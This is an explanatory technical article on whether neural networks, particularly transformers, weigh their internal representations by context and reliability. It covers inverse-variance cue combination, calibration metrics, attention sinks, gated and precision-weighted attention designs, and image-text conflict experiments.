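# Can neural networks reliably weigh their own internal representations by context?

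## What it would mean for a network to weigh its own representations

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a long series of simple operations. Training sets the network's parameters, the stored numbers that determine what each operation does. Engineers usually call these parameters "weights", but in this subject a weight also means the share of influence that one piece of information has on a result. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text one piece at a time.

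A neural network holds many pieces of information at once, and they can point to different answers. Its output depends on how much weight each piece gets. Research on human perception has produced a well-studied policy for such cases, which is to weight each source in proportion to how trustworthy it is at that moment. It is hard to establish whether neural networks reliably follow anything like this policy, partly because people mean several different things by the claim that they do.

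### A question and a doubtful passage

Suppose someone asks a language model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and pastes in a page from a badly scanned guidebook. The bridge opened in 1932, but the scan swaps the last two digits and gives 1923. The model's training text contained the right date many times, so its parameters make it more likely to answer 1932, but the prompt makes 1923 more likely. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

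The model starts by cutting the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, a transformer (the design behind most large language models) keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers that can be thousands long. The layers run in order, and each one reads from the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back. What an early layer writes therefore stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. An operation called attention moves information between positions, so the date on the page can reach the position where the answer will appear.

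A representation is a pattern in this activity that carries information about something. It is often a direction, and the further the activity lies along it, the more strongly the network registers something like "the page gives 1923". Just before the network answers, the residual stream might hold a representation of the date from the page, another of the date from training, and perhaps one of the scan's poor quality.

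After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token that could come next. If each year were a single token, the result might be 0.7 for 1932 and 0.2 for 1923. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the fact. A model with no uncertainty about the date may still split its probability between answers that begin "1932" and answers that begin "It opened in".

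To test whether the network detects the poor scan at all, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell clean pages from garbled ones using the model's activations on thousands of prompts. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information about whether a page is clean or garbled, though the model may not use it.

Testing whether a network uses a representation requires a causal intervention. A researcher might run the model once with a clean page and once with the garbled one, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer moves from one date towards the other. If it does, that activation can influence the choice. If it doesn't, the activation may play no part in the choice, or other parts of the network may have compensated for the change.

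### The inverse-variance rule

The policy of weighting by trustworthiness has an exact form for numerical estimates. Suppose two instruments measure the same length, and each makes random errors with a known variance (the average squared size of the error). If the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and centre on zero, and nothing else is known about the length, then the best estimate is a weighted average in which each source's weight is its inverse variance divided by the sum of the inverse variances:

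$$\hat{s} = \sum_i w_i \hat{s}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

"Best" means that no other weights give the combined estimate a smaller variance. The inverse of a variance also has a name, precision.

Suppose the first instrument reads 10 with variance 1, and the second reads 15 with variance 4. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. If damage to the first instrument raises its variance to 16, its precision drops to 0.0625, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the same two readings combine to 14. A system with fixed equal weights would produce 12.5 in both cases.

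Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people behave this way. Four observers judged the height of a raised ridge, about 55 mm on average, which they saw in a stereoscopic display and felt between finger and thumb through force-feedback devices. The experimenters first measured how precisely the observers judged height by sight alone and by touch alone. They used the variances from these measurements to predict the observers' performance with both senses together. They could also make vision worse by scattering the dots of the display in depth. In the combined trials, the seen and felt heights sometimes differed by up to 6 mm, so the experimenters could work out from the observers' judgements how much weight each sense received.

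With a clean display, observers needed a height difference of about 4% to judge by sight and 8.5% to judge by touch. At the highest noise level, they needed 20% by sight. Given these thresholds, the rule predicts that the visual weight falls from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the noise increases, and the weights Ernst and Banks measured fell in much the same way. The sample was only four people, but the prediction came from the single-sense trials alone, so the experimenters could not adjust it to fit the combined data. Because the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, the observers' nervous systems must have set the weights within the one second each stimulus lasted.

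Averaging makes no sense for the bridge, since nobody should answer 1927 or 1928. Even for heights, Ernst and Banks expected that a large enough discrepancy might lead the nervous system to discount one source entirely. When two answers are incompatible, the equivalent rule is to compare the odds that each is right. Suppose the model's stored dates are right 95% of the time for famous bridges, and badly scanned pages are right 60% of the time. If the two dates disagree, one of them is right, and the sources' errors are independent, the probability that the stored date is right is (0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6), or about 93%. For an obscure footbridge whose stored date is right only 20% of the time, the model should prefer the date on the same bad page, which has about an 86% probability of being right.

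### Attention as precision weighting

Neuroscientists applied the same idea to attention. Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, proposed that attending to something means inferring how precise the information from it is. The proposal is part of predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain's visual hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the error in the prediction. The brain multiplies that error by its expected precision, so an error of 5 counts as 1.25 when the precision is 0.25. Brown and Friston (2013) restate the proposal in *The functional anatomy of attention*, writing that the brain has to infer both the content of what it sees and the confidence to place in it.

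Brown and Friston looked for such a mechanism in 14 volunteers, who pressed a button when a target appeared on a screen. An arrow shown beforehand usually pointed to the side where the target would appear. For targets on the left, the volunteers responded in 333 milliseconds on average when the arrow had been correct and 355 when it had been misleading. Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields best fitted a model in which the arrow changed the gain (the amplification) of cells that signal prediction errors. All the models compared were predictive coding models, so the result is better evidence that gain changes than that gain represents precision.

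There is also a philosophical objection. In *Attention in the predictive mind*, Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017) accepted that the proposal explains several attention phenomena but argued that it can't explain all of them. For example, a person straining to hear a faint voice in a noisy room attends to a poor signal because it matters. Relevance and reliability are both reasons to give something more weight, so an observer who sees only the weight go up cannot tell which was the reason.

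Attention in transformers also selects information, but its definition contains no variance term. *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a layer that carries an explicit uncertainty estimate from token to token, and lists standard attention among the designs that lack one. If a transformer weighs information by reliability, it must have learned to do so during training.

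### Four claims

"The network weighs its representations by context" can mean any of the following, roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Weights change with context. The guidebook page influences the answer more in some prompts than in others.
2. The weights track reliability. The page counts for more when it is more likely to be right.
3. The model holds an estimate of its own reliability. Some activity inside the network carries information about how likely its answer is to be right.
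4. The model can act on that estimate or report it. It checks another source when the estimate is low, or tells the user that the date is doubtful.

A network can weigh its representations by context without weighing them by reliability. For example, a model might rely on the page when it comes at the end of the prompt and on its stored date when the page comes at the beginning. This fully counts as weighing by context, but the model would produce 1923 as readily from a garbled scan as from a clean one.

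Reliability weighting doesn't require an estimate of how good the final answer is. Under the inverse-variance rule, variances of 1 and 4 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and so do variances of 100 and 400. But the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8 in the first case and 80 in the second. A system that passed on only the weighted average could therefore weight its sources perfectly without keeping any information about how reliable the result was.

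A network may not need to compute the variances. Ernst and Banks sketched a scheme with two populations of neurons, one for sight and one for touch, in which each neuron responds most to a particular height. A clear stimulus produces a sharp peak of activity across its population, and a noisy stimulus produces a broad one. Multiplying the two patterns point by point gives a product whose peak lies closer to the sharper of the two. No neuron in this scheme represents a variance or a weight. The breadth of each peak does seem to be an implicit estimate of reliability, but it remains a question whether anything else in the system can access it.

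A network can also estimate uncertainty without including the estimate in its output. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained small networks to combine two noisy inputs into a single number. The only feedback was the correct number, so the output had no place for uncertainty. They then froze the network's hidden layer (the units between input and output) and connected it, along with an additional input, to a new network. After training, the new network combined all three inputs almost optimally. It probably could not have done this unless the frozen layer had preserved how uncertain the original two inputs were, although using that information required new training.

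A model can satisfy one of the stronger of the four claims without satisfying the weaker ones. For example, it could learn to state appropriately low confidence about obscure bridges even if the quality of any page it received had no effect on its answers. Evidence for a stronger claim therefore doesn't automatically support the weaker ones.

### Monitoring and control

The fourth claim joins two abilities, reporting and acting, for which psychology's standard terms are monitoring and control. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a study of what people know about their own memories, divides the mind into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the reverse flow, by which the meta level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object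 level is doing.

Either can be present without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. In the bridge example, this would be a model that answers 1923 even though it has an accurate internal signal that 1923 is probably wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-assessment in language models, uses the same division and reports that such information often doesn't change what a model does.

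Control can also rely on inaccurate monitoring. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students studied each item on a list for as long as they liked, with instructions to continue until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items. The students regulated their study using a very inaccurate judgement of what they had learned.

Nelson and Narens also wanted psychologists to treat people's reports about themselves as behaviour to explain, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to learn what it shows correctly and what it distorts. An early astronomer, by contrast, took whatever appeared in the telescope as a true picture of the sky. A language model's statement "I am 90% sure" should also be treated as behaviour to explain. We can learn how far to trust it only by comparing it with the model's actual accuracy or internal activity.

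### Scoring confidence

Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy requires more than one number. Suppose a model answers ten questions about bridges. It states 90% confidence in each of five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in each of the other five, two of which are right.

Calibration is agreement between how confident a network is in its answers and how often they are right. To compute the usual calibration error, one groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated network has an error of zero. If a network has two groups of answers of equal size, one with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy and the other with 60% confidence and 40% accuracy, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the calibration error is 0.15.

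The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average.

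Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Take two models that each answer four questions and get three right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the three right answers | 75% | 60% |
| Confidence in the wrong answer | 75% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.425 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.1825 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A gives every answer 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, so a user can't tell from its confidence which of the four dates to check. Model B is badly calibrated but gives its one wrong answer the lowest confidence. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so the two models score nearly the same. Model B's fault is also much easier to fix. Someone with enough past answers could replace "60%" and "50%" with the actual accuracy of answers given those labels,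 but no relabelling would help Model A.

Good discrimination alone is not evidence of self-knowledge. A model can score well by stating high confidence about famous bridges and low confidence about obscure ones, and an outsider could do the same from the questions alone. The score also depends on the difficulty of the task. To correct for difficulty, psychologists divide the sensitivity of a person's confidence (meta-d′) by their sensitivity on the task itself (d′), as Liu and colleagues describe. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer, and a ratio below 1 means that it reflects only part of that evidence.

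## What attention and gating can compute

The equations of a transformer are short enough to work through by hand. They show what a network of this design could do with a good source and a bad one. A particular model's behavior also depends on its parameters, which the equations don't specify.

### How attention sets a weight

Each attention layer has parallel units called heads, often dozens of them. At every token position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: the query, the key and the value. The query at the current position and the key at an earlier one determine how much weight the earlier position gets. The value is the information the earlier position contributes.

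The head first takes the dot product of the query with each key, which means multiplying them component by component and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components in a key. An operation called softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, and one more matrix maps it back into the residual stream:

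$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose a prompt gives the opening years of two bridges, 1932 for the Sydney Harbour Bridge and 1937 for the Golden Gate Bridge. Keys have four components. The first is 1 for an opening year and the second is 1 for anything about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. At the position where the answer will appear, the query is (2, 2, 0, 0). The key for 1932 is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the key for 1937 is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the dot products are 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the values are (1, 0) for 1932 and (0, 1) for 1937, the head outputs (0.73, 0.27).

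If the garbled guidebook page, which gives 1923 for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, replaces the Golden Gate passage, the key for 1923 is (1, 1, 0, 0), the same as the key for the true date. Both scores are 2, so both weights are 0.5. The formula measures how well a key matches a query, and a false passage can match as well as a true one.

An earlier layer can change this. Suppose it detects the broken spelling around 1923 and writes a marker into the residual stream, and the key matrix copies that marker into the third component of the key, giving (1, 1, 1, 0). If the query has −4 in its third component, the dot product for the garbled date drops to 0, while the one for the clean date stays at 4. The scores are then 2 for the clean date and 0 for the garbled one, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

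This discount needs a detector in an earlier layer, a key matrix that picks up the detector's output, and a query matrix that penalises it. If the query's third component were 0, the sign of unreliability in the key would not affect the attention score. The unreliability must also be detectable. A neatly printed page with a wrong date contains nothing for the detector to pick up, unless the model's stored knowledge contradicts the date.

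### Weights that must sum to one

Softmax weights also depend only on how the sources' scores compare with each other, so a head can't give all its sources a low weight. Two garbled passages with equal scores get 0.5 each, just as two clean ones would.

Trained heads commonly get around this by putting nearly all their weight on a token that contributes almost nothing, usually the first one in the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require one. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of all the preceding tokens at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put almost all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger.

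The proof works by contradiction. If the head gave ordinary tokens substantial weight at a position where it has to output zero, its value matrix would have to turn those tokens into almost nothing. But the same matrix has to pass those tokens on at the trigger, where the output is their average. It can't do both, so the weight has to go to the first token, which carries no content and can have a value of zero. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some position.

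He also showed that the sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to one. If ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) replaces softmax, that constraint is gone, and a single layer can solve the task with no attention on the first token. As the theorems predict, the small softmax models he trained developed strong sinks, and the small ReLU models solved the task without them.

Ran-Milo points to two heads of this kind that other researchers found in working language models. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B spreads its attention widely over code, but on Wikipedia text its attention collapses onto the first token. These are clear cases of context weighting, since the type of text switches the whole head on or off, but the switching doesn't depend on whether the text is correct.

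A sink could in principle restore the lost level. If the bridge example included a sink with a fixed score of 1, two clean passages with scores of 2 would together receive 84% of the weight, and two garbled ones with scores of 0 would receive 42%. The head would then contribute less when all its sources were poor. The passages would always receive some weight, though, because softmax gives no exact zeros. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, connects this to the extreme scores that develop in heads that have learned to do nothing, because the weights on other tokens get close to zero only if the gap between the sink's score and theirs becomes very large.

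### Gates and routers

A transformer's feed-forward layers, which sit between its attention layers and process each position separately, can also weight features according to the input. In most recent models these layers are gated. Each layer computes two sets of features from the same vector and multiplies them component by component, so one set can amplify or suppress the other. For example, a feature that detects garbled text could shut off a feature that carries the date.

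A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only those with the highest scores. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses models with 128 experts, of which 8 run for each token, so about 2.5 billion of the 15 billion parameters are active at a time.

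Routers usually score an expert by how well it matches the token. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that such a score cannot distinguish an expert that doesn't suit the token from one that predicts poorly. It proposes giving each expert a separate precision, computed from the variance of that expert's prediction errors. The argument is too strong when the input itself shows that something is wrong, because ordinary training can then build a detector like the one for the garbled page. It is more convincing when only a record of past errors would reveal the problem.

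The main subject of Qiu and colleagues was a gate on attention itself. After a head has computed its output $Y$, the gate multiplies each component by a number between 0 and 1:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $X$ is the residual stream at the current position (after normalisation), $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ is componentwise multiplication. A gate near zero directly reduces the head's output to almost nothing, so the head doesn't need a sink.

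"Gated Attention for Large Language Models" compared about 30 variants of gated attention. In mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens, the best gate lowered perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Extra parameters don't explain the gain. Adding four more experts added twice as many parameters as the gate but lowered perplexity only to 5.964, while a gate with a single number per head added just 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792. The best gate also reduced the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

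To find out how much of the improvement depended on the input, Qiu and colleagues trained a gate with fixed values. It achieved about two-fifths of the improvement, with a perplexity of 5.917, so most of it came from letting the gate change with context. On average, the best gate let through only about 12% of what it received.

The gate's position also mattered. A signal that a source is unreliable would most naturally act on the value, before attention mixes the sources, because it could then discount that source for every later position. A gate there reached 5.820. The more successful gate acts after the mixing, and its setting depends on the position that receives the information. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it filters out context irrelevant to the current token. That is weighting by relevance, and their experiments did not vary how reliable the context was.

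### Large weights with small effects

Attention weights are easy to extract and display, and researchers long used them to judge which words a model had relied on. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They worked mostly with recurrent networks that had an attention layer on top, and found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. For many inputs, they could also construct a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

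Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, although a real model has to produce its weights for every input from one set of parameters. They found it harder to train a whole model to produce misleading weights. They also imposed both sets of weights on a simpler network, where the original weights were more useful than the misleading ones. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation.

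Part of the disagreement arises because a source's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. In BERT, an early transformer, some tokens with very large weights contributed little because their value vectors were short. The attention sink is an extreme case.

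*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) considers attention over two sources with values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Moving weight $\delta$ from source 2 to source 1 changes the output by $\delta(v_1 - v_2)$. If two passages both give the year 1932 and have the same value, even a large shift of attention between them does not change the output. A study that reported only the weights would record that shift without showing that it had no effect on the output.

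Researchers now mostly settle questions of influence with causal interventions, or by calculating how the output responds to small changes. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, split this response into three parts. Let $x_m$ be the representation at position $m$, and $F_r$ the output of a head at position $r$. The derivative of $F_r$ with respect to $x_m$ is the sum of value transport $T$, key gating $G_{\text{key}}$ and, only when $m = r$, query gating $G_{\text{query}}$:

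$$T = \alpha_{rm}W_{VO}, \qquad G_{\text{key}} = T\,(x_m-\mu_r)(W_{QK}^\top x_r)^\top, \qquad G_{\text{query}} = W_{VO}\,\Sigma_r W_{QK}^\top$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices. The vector $\mu_r$ is the attention-weighted average of the representations the head attends to, and $\Sigma_r$ is their covariance, which measures how much they differ.

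In the bridge example, suppose the representation of the date on the scanned page changes slightly. Value transport is the resulting change in what the date contributes at its existing attention weight. Key gating is the effect of the change in that weight. Query gating occurs only when the representation at the answer position changes, for example because an earlier layer has written the stored date there. This change can redirect attention among all the sources.

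The covariance limits what query gating can do. If all the sources have identical representations, the covariance is zero and redirecting attention has no effect. If there are two sources whose representations differ by $\Delta$ along one direction, the covariance along that direction is $\alpha(1-\alpha)\Delta^2$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of one of them. This equals $0.25\Delta^2$ when the weights are equal and about $0.01\Delta^2$ when one source already has 99% of the weight. A small change in the query therefore does little to redirect a head that already gives one source nearly all the weight.

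Do and Thai looked for small differences between representations that would shrink if the weights stayed fixed but grow if the weights could respond. At one position in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional space in which every direction behaves this way. They also found such directions in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, though they used only two prompts per model and a 64-dimensional sample of each model's activation space. So whether a difference shrinks or grows across a layer can depend on how the weights respond. The analysis applies equally to differences that improve an answer and differences that make it worse.

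### Adding reliability as a separate term

Softmax attention needs only a small addition to follow the inverse-variance rule. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, adding the logarithm of a source's precision to its score multiplies its weight by that precision. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) makes this change. If $\alpha_{tj}$ is the ordinary attention weight and $\bar\lambda_j$ the precision of position $j$, the new weight is:

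$$\tilde\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\alpha_{tj}\,\bar\lambda_j}{\sum_m \alpha_{tm}\,\bar\lambda_m}$$

Two passages that match the query equally well now get weights in proportion to their precisions, like the two instruments' measurements of the same length. Relevance and reliability have separate terms, so either can change without the other.

Each source needs its own precision here. *Affinity Is Not Enough* mentions an interpretation in which ordinary attention already weights by precision, with the softmax temperature (a number that divides all the scores) as a single precision shared by every source. Halving the temperature would change weights of 0.73 and 0.27 into 0.88 and 0.12. But it would leave equal scores equal, so it could not favour a clean page over a garbled one that matches the query equally well.

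The hard part is obtaining the precisions. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) supplies them from outside the network. A central language model reads responses from several advisors, and the system keeps an estimate $p_k$ of each advisor's reliability. It adds $\gamma \log(p_k / p_{\max})$ to the attention scores of every token in advisor $k$'s response, where $p_{\max}$ is the estimate for the best advisor. With $\gamma = 1$ and estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, the weaker advisor's tokens keep two-thirds of their weight before softmax normalises it. With $\gamma = 3$, they keep about 30%. The method does not require training the central model. It does weight sources by reliability, but the estimates come from outside that model, so it provides no evidence that a model can judge its sources for itself.

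### Robust Filter Attention

Racioppo (2026), in *Robust Filter Attention*, derives precisions from a model of how information ages. The layer treats each token as a noisy measurement of a hidden state that drifts as the text goes on. To estimate the state at the current position, it carries every earlier measurement forward with a learned linear rule and calculates how far off the result is likely to be. For a measurement that is $\Delta$ steps old, the variance is:

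$$\Sigma(\Delta) = \tilde\sigma^2\left(1-e^{-2\mu\Delta}\right) + \eta^2 e^{-2\mu\Delta} + \gamma^2$$

The first term is the random drift since the measurement, the second is the measurement's own noise, which fades at the rate $\mu$, and the third is a fixed minimum. Each head learns its own values for these quantities. If drift is the larger source of error, the variance grows with distance and the head gives more weight to recent tokens. With $\tilde\sigma^2 = 4$, $\eta^2 = 1$ and no minimum, the variance rises from 1 for the current token towards 4 for very old ones, so the precision falls from 1 towards 0.25. If measurement noise is larger, the variance shrinks with distance and the head gives more weight to older tokens.

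Racioppo also allows for measurements that are worse than this formula predicts. He gives every measurement its own unknown noise scale and averages over the possibilities. That replaces the bell curve with a Student-t distribution, in which large errors are less surprising. A token that disagrees strongly with the current estimate is then more likely to be a bad measurement, and its weight falls accordingly:

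$$w_{ij} \propto \left(1+\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\nu}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

Here $d_{ij}^2$ is the squared disagreement divided by the variance, $\nu$ sets how common large errors are, and $\kappa$ sets how steeply the weight falls. The final weight is this factor times the precision. With $\kappa = 2$, a token with a precision of 1 and a squared disagreement of $3\nu$ gets a weight of 1/16. For a token with the same squared disagreement but a precision of 1/3, $d^2$ drops to $\nu$ and the weight is 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The less precise token gets more weight because the same disagreement counts less against a measurement that was expected to be less accurate.

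This comes much closer to reliability weighting than an ordinary dot product does, but it weights inputs by how well they agree with the current estimate. A garbled date that conflicts with the estimate loses weight, and so does a correct date if the estimate is wrong. In the strict model, queries, keys and values would share one matrix, but Racioppo lets training set them separately, so the disagreement is between learned features and need not correspond to an error about anything.

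He trained small six-layer models on 512-token passages from Wikipedia articles and measured their perplexity on longer ones. He compared Robust Filter Attention with two standard ways of encoding token positions in a transformer. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. The main version of Robust Filter Attention ties each head's rate of forgetting to its fastest rotation, and another version uses a faster rate.

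| Perplexity on WikiText-103 (lower is better) | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.93 | 40.55 | 100.63 | 202.36 |
| ALiBi | 28.59 | 27.30 | 26.54 | 26.30 |
| Robust Filter Attention, main version | 27.54 | 26.73 | 29.46 | 37.19 |
| Main version without the variance formula | 27.69 | 28.71 | 38.11 | 62.83 |
| Version with faster forgetting | 27.91 | 26.68 | 26.37 | 28.16 |

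At the length used in training, the variance formula improves perplexity by only 0.15. It matters much more on long passages, but there ALiBi's plain distance penalty does better than either version. Results on BabyLM, a second text collection, followed the same pattern. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 52.86 for RoPE, 22.25 for the main version and 17.51 for ALiBi.

Racioppo attributes the weakness on long passages to overcounting. The derivation assumes that different tokens have independent errors, as the inverse-variance rule requires. But two tokens from a thousand steps back have undergone almost the same drift, so they largely share their errors. A hundred such tokens might provide little more information than one, yet the layer adds up their precisions as if they were independent. In heads where the variance levels off with distance, every additional old token keeps a fixed share of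 the weight, and the error grows with the length of the text. ALiBi avoids this because its penalty keeps growing with distance.

Another restriction matters more for the garbled scan. Racioppo makes the variance depend only on distance so that the method needs no more compute than ordinary attention. A clean page and a garbled page at the same distance therefore start with the same precision. A token's content affects its weight only through how much it differs from the current estimate.

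### Kalman Linear Attention

The layer that Shaj and colleagues designed doesn't have this restriction, because it computes a precision from each token. It is based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Instead of comparing the current position with every earlier one, it keeps a running estimate and a running precision $\lambda$, and updates both at each token:

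$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\bar a^2 + \bar p\,\lambda_{t-1}} + k_t^2\Lambda_t$$

The fraction is the precision left over from the past after the old estimate decays by a factor $\bar a$ and drift adds variance $\bar p$. The other term is the precision of the new token, $\Lambda_t$, scaled by a key, $k_t$. When $\bar a$ and $k_t$ both equal 1, the new token's share of the updated estimate is $\Lambda_t/\lambda_t$.

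Suppose the running precision is 4 and the new token's precision is 1. Without drift, the total becomes 5 and the token gets a weight of 0.2. If the drift variance is 0.25, the old precision falls to 2 before the update, so the total is 3 and the token gets a weight of 1/3. A garbled token with a precision of 0.1 would get a weight below 0.05. The weight depends on the token and on how much precision the layer has already accumulated.

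Without drift, the running precision grows indefinitely and new tokens eventually have almost no effect. When Shaj and colleagues set drift to zero, accuracy fell by 14.9 percentage points on a task that requires copying selected tokens and by 12.1 on one that requires compressing a passage. Accuracy on memorisation and exact recall tasks hardly changed.

Shaj and colleagues also trained language models with 180 million parameters on 10.9 billion tokens. Averaged over eight tests of common sense and language understanding, a model built entirely from the new layers scored 42.8%, slightly above a standard transformer (42.2%) and Mamba (42.3%), a design that also keeps a running state. A transformer with only its last attention layer replaced scored 45.0%. The model built entirely from the new layers did worse than the transformer on LAMBADA (22.4% against 28.8%), which they describe as a clean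 copying task. They did not test very long contexts.

The learned precisions may not measure reliability. The variance in the copying task generally fell as evidence accumulated, with sharp spikes at the tokens the model had to copy. Shaj and colleagues treat these curves as a guide to how the layer filters information and don't claim that the uncertainty is calibrated. Training favors whatever precisions help predict the next token, so a token can get a high precision because it matters to the task, even if it isn't reliable. Calling a quantity "precision" therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity between relevance and reliability that Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole found in theories of human attention.

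### From design to behaviour

The architecture establishes only one of the four claims, that weights change with context. Attention scores, gates and the choice of experts all depend on the input, so different prompts produce different weights except under special parameter settings. Attention sinks and gates show that trained models rely heavily on this dependence on context.

The same equations allow a network to weight its representations by reliability but don't require it to. In the bridge example, a query component of −4 gave the garbled date a weight of 0.12, whereas +4 would give it 0.88. Both networks have the same architecture, and only training can make one more likely than the other.

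Training can produce useful context-dependent weighting, at least on simple problems. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) trained transformers without softmax on regression problems. Each prompt held 20 examples with 10 input variables, and the amount of noise differed from prompt to prompt. Good predictions require relying less on the examples in noisier prompts. When the range of noise levels was wide, the trained networks clearly outperformed standard regression methods with a built-in noise estimate, even though those methods could invert matrices and the networks could not. But the training varied the noise throughout and scored every prediction against the right answer, while text from the internet seldom comes with such a direct signal of which passages are wrong.

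The architecture is even weaker evidence about whether a model holds an estimate of its own reliability. An ordinary transformer has no designated place for one, although any direction in the residual stream could come to represent it. Attention weights are a poor place to look because softmax gives two bad sources the same weights as two good ones. Kalman Linear Attention does track the precision of its estimates, but the language models built by Shaj and colleagues pass only the estimates from one layer to the next, so later layers receive no direct information about the uncertainty of earlier ones.

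## Experiments that vary the reliability of the evidence

We cannot tell from a transformer's design whether training has taught it to rely less on poor evidence. Researchers can test this much as Ernst and Banks tested people, by making one source of evidence less reliable and measuring how far the answer moves towards the other. Many of these experiments use vision-language models, which take in both images and text, because researchers can blur an image without changing the text.

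### Conflicts between an image and a passage

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six vision-language models an image and a sentence that disagreed about a simple fact. For example, the image might show a red square while the sentence described it as blue. To make the image harder to interpret, they shrank the square, covered part of it or added other shapes. To make the text harder, they gave the colour indirectly, for example by saying that the square was the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

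They first gave each model the two sources separately and measured its uncertainty as the entropy of its answer token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If $H^{(t)}$ is the entropy with the text alone and $H^{(v)}$ the entropy with the image alone, the relative uncertainty of the text is:

$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,(H^{(t)} - H^{(v)})}{H^{(t)} + H^{(v)}}$$

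If the entropy is 0.5 for the text and 1.5 for the image, the text's relative uncertainty is −1, which means the model is more certain of the text. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as the text's relative uncertainty rose.

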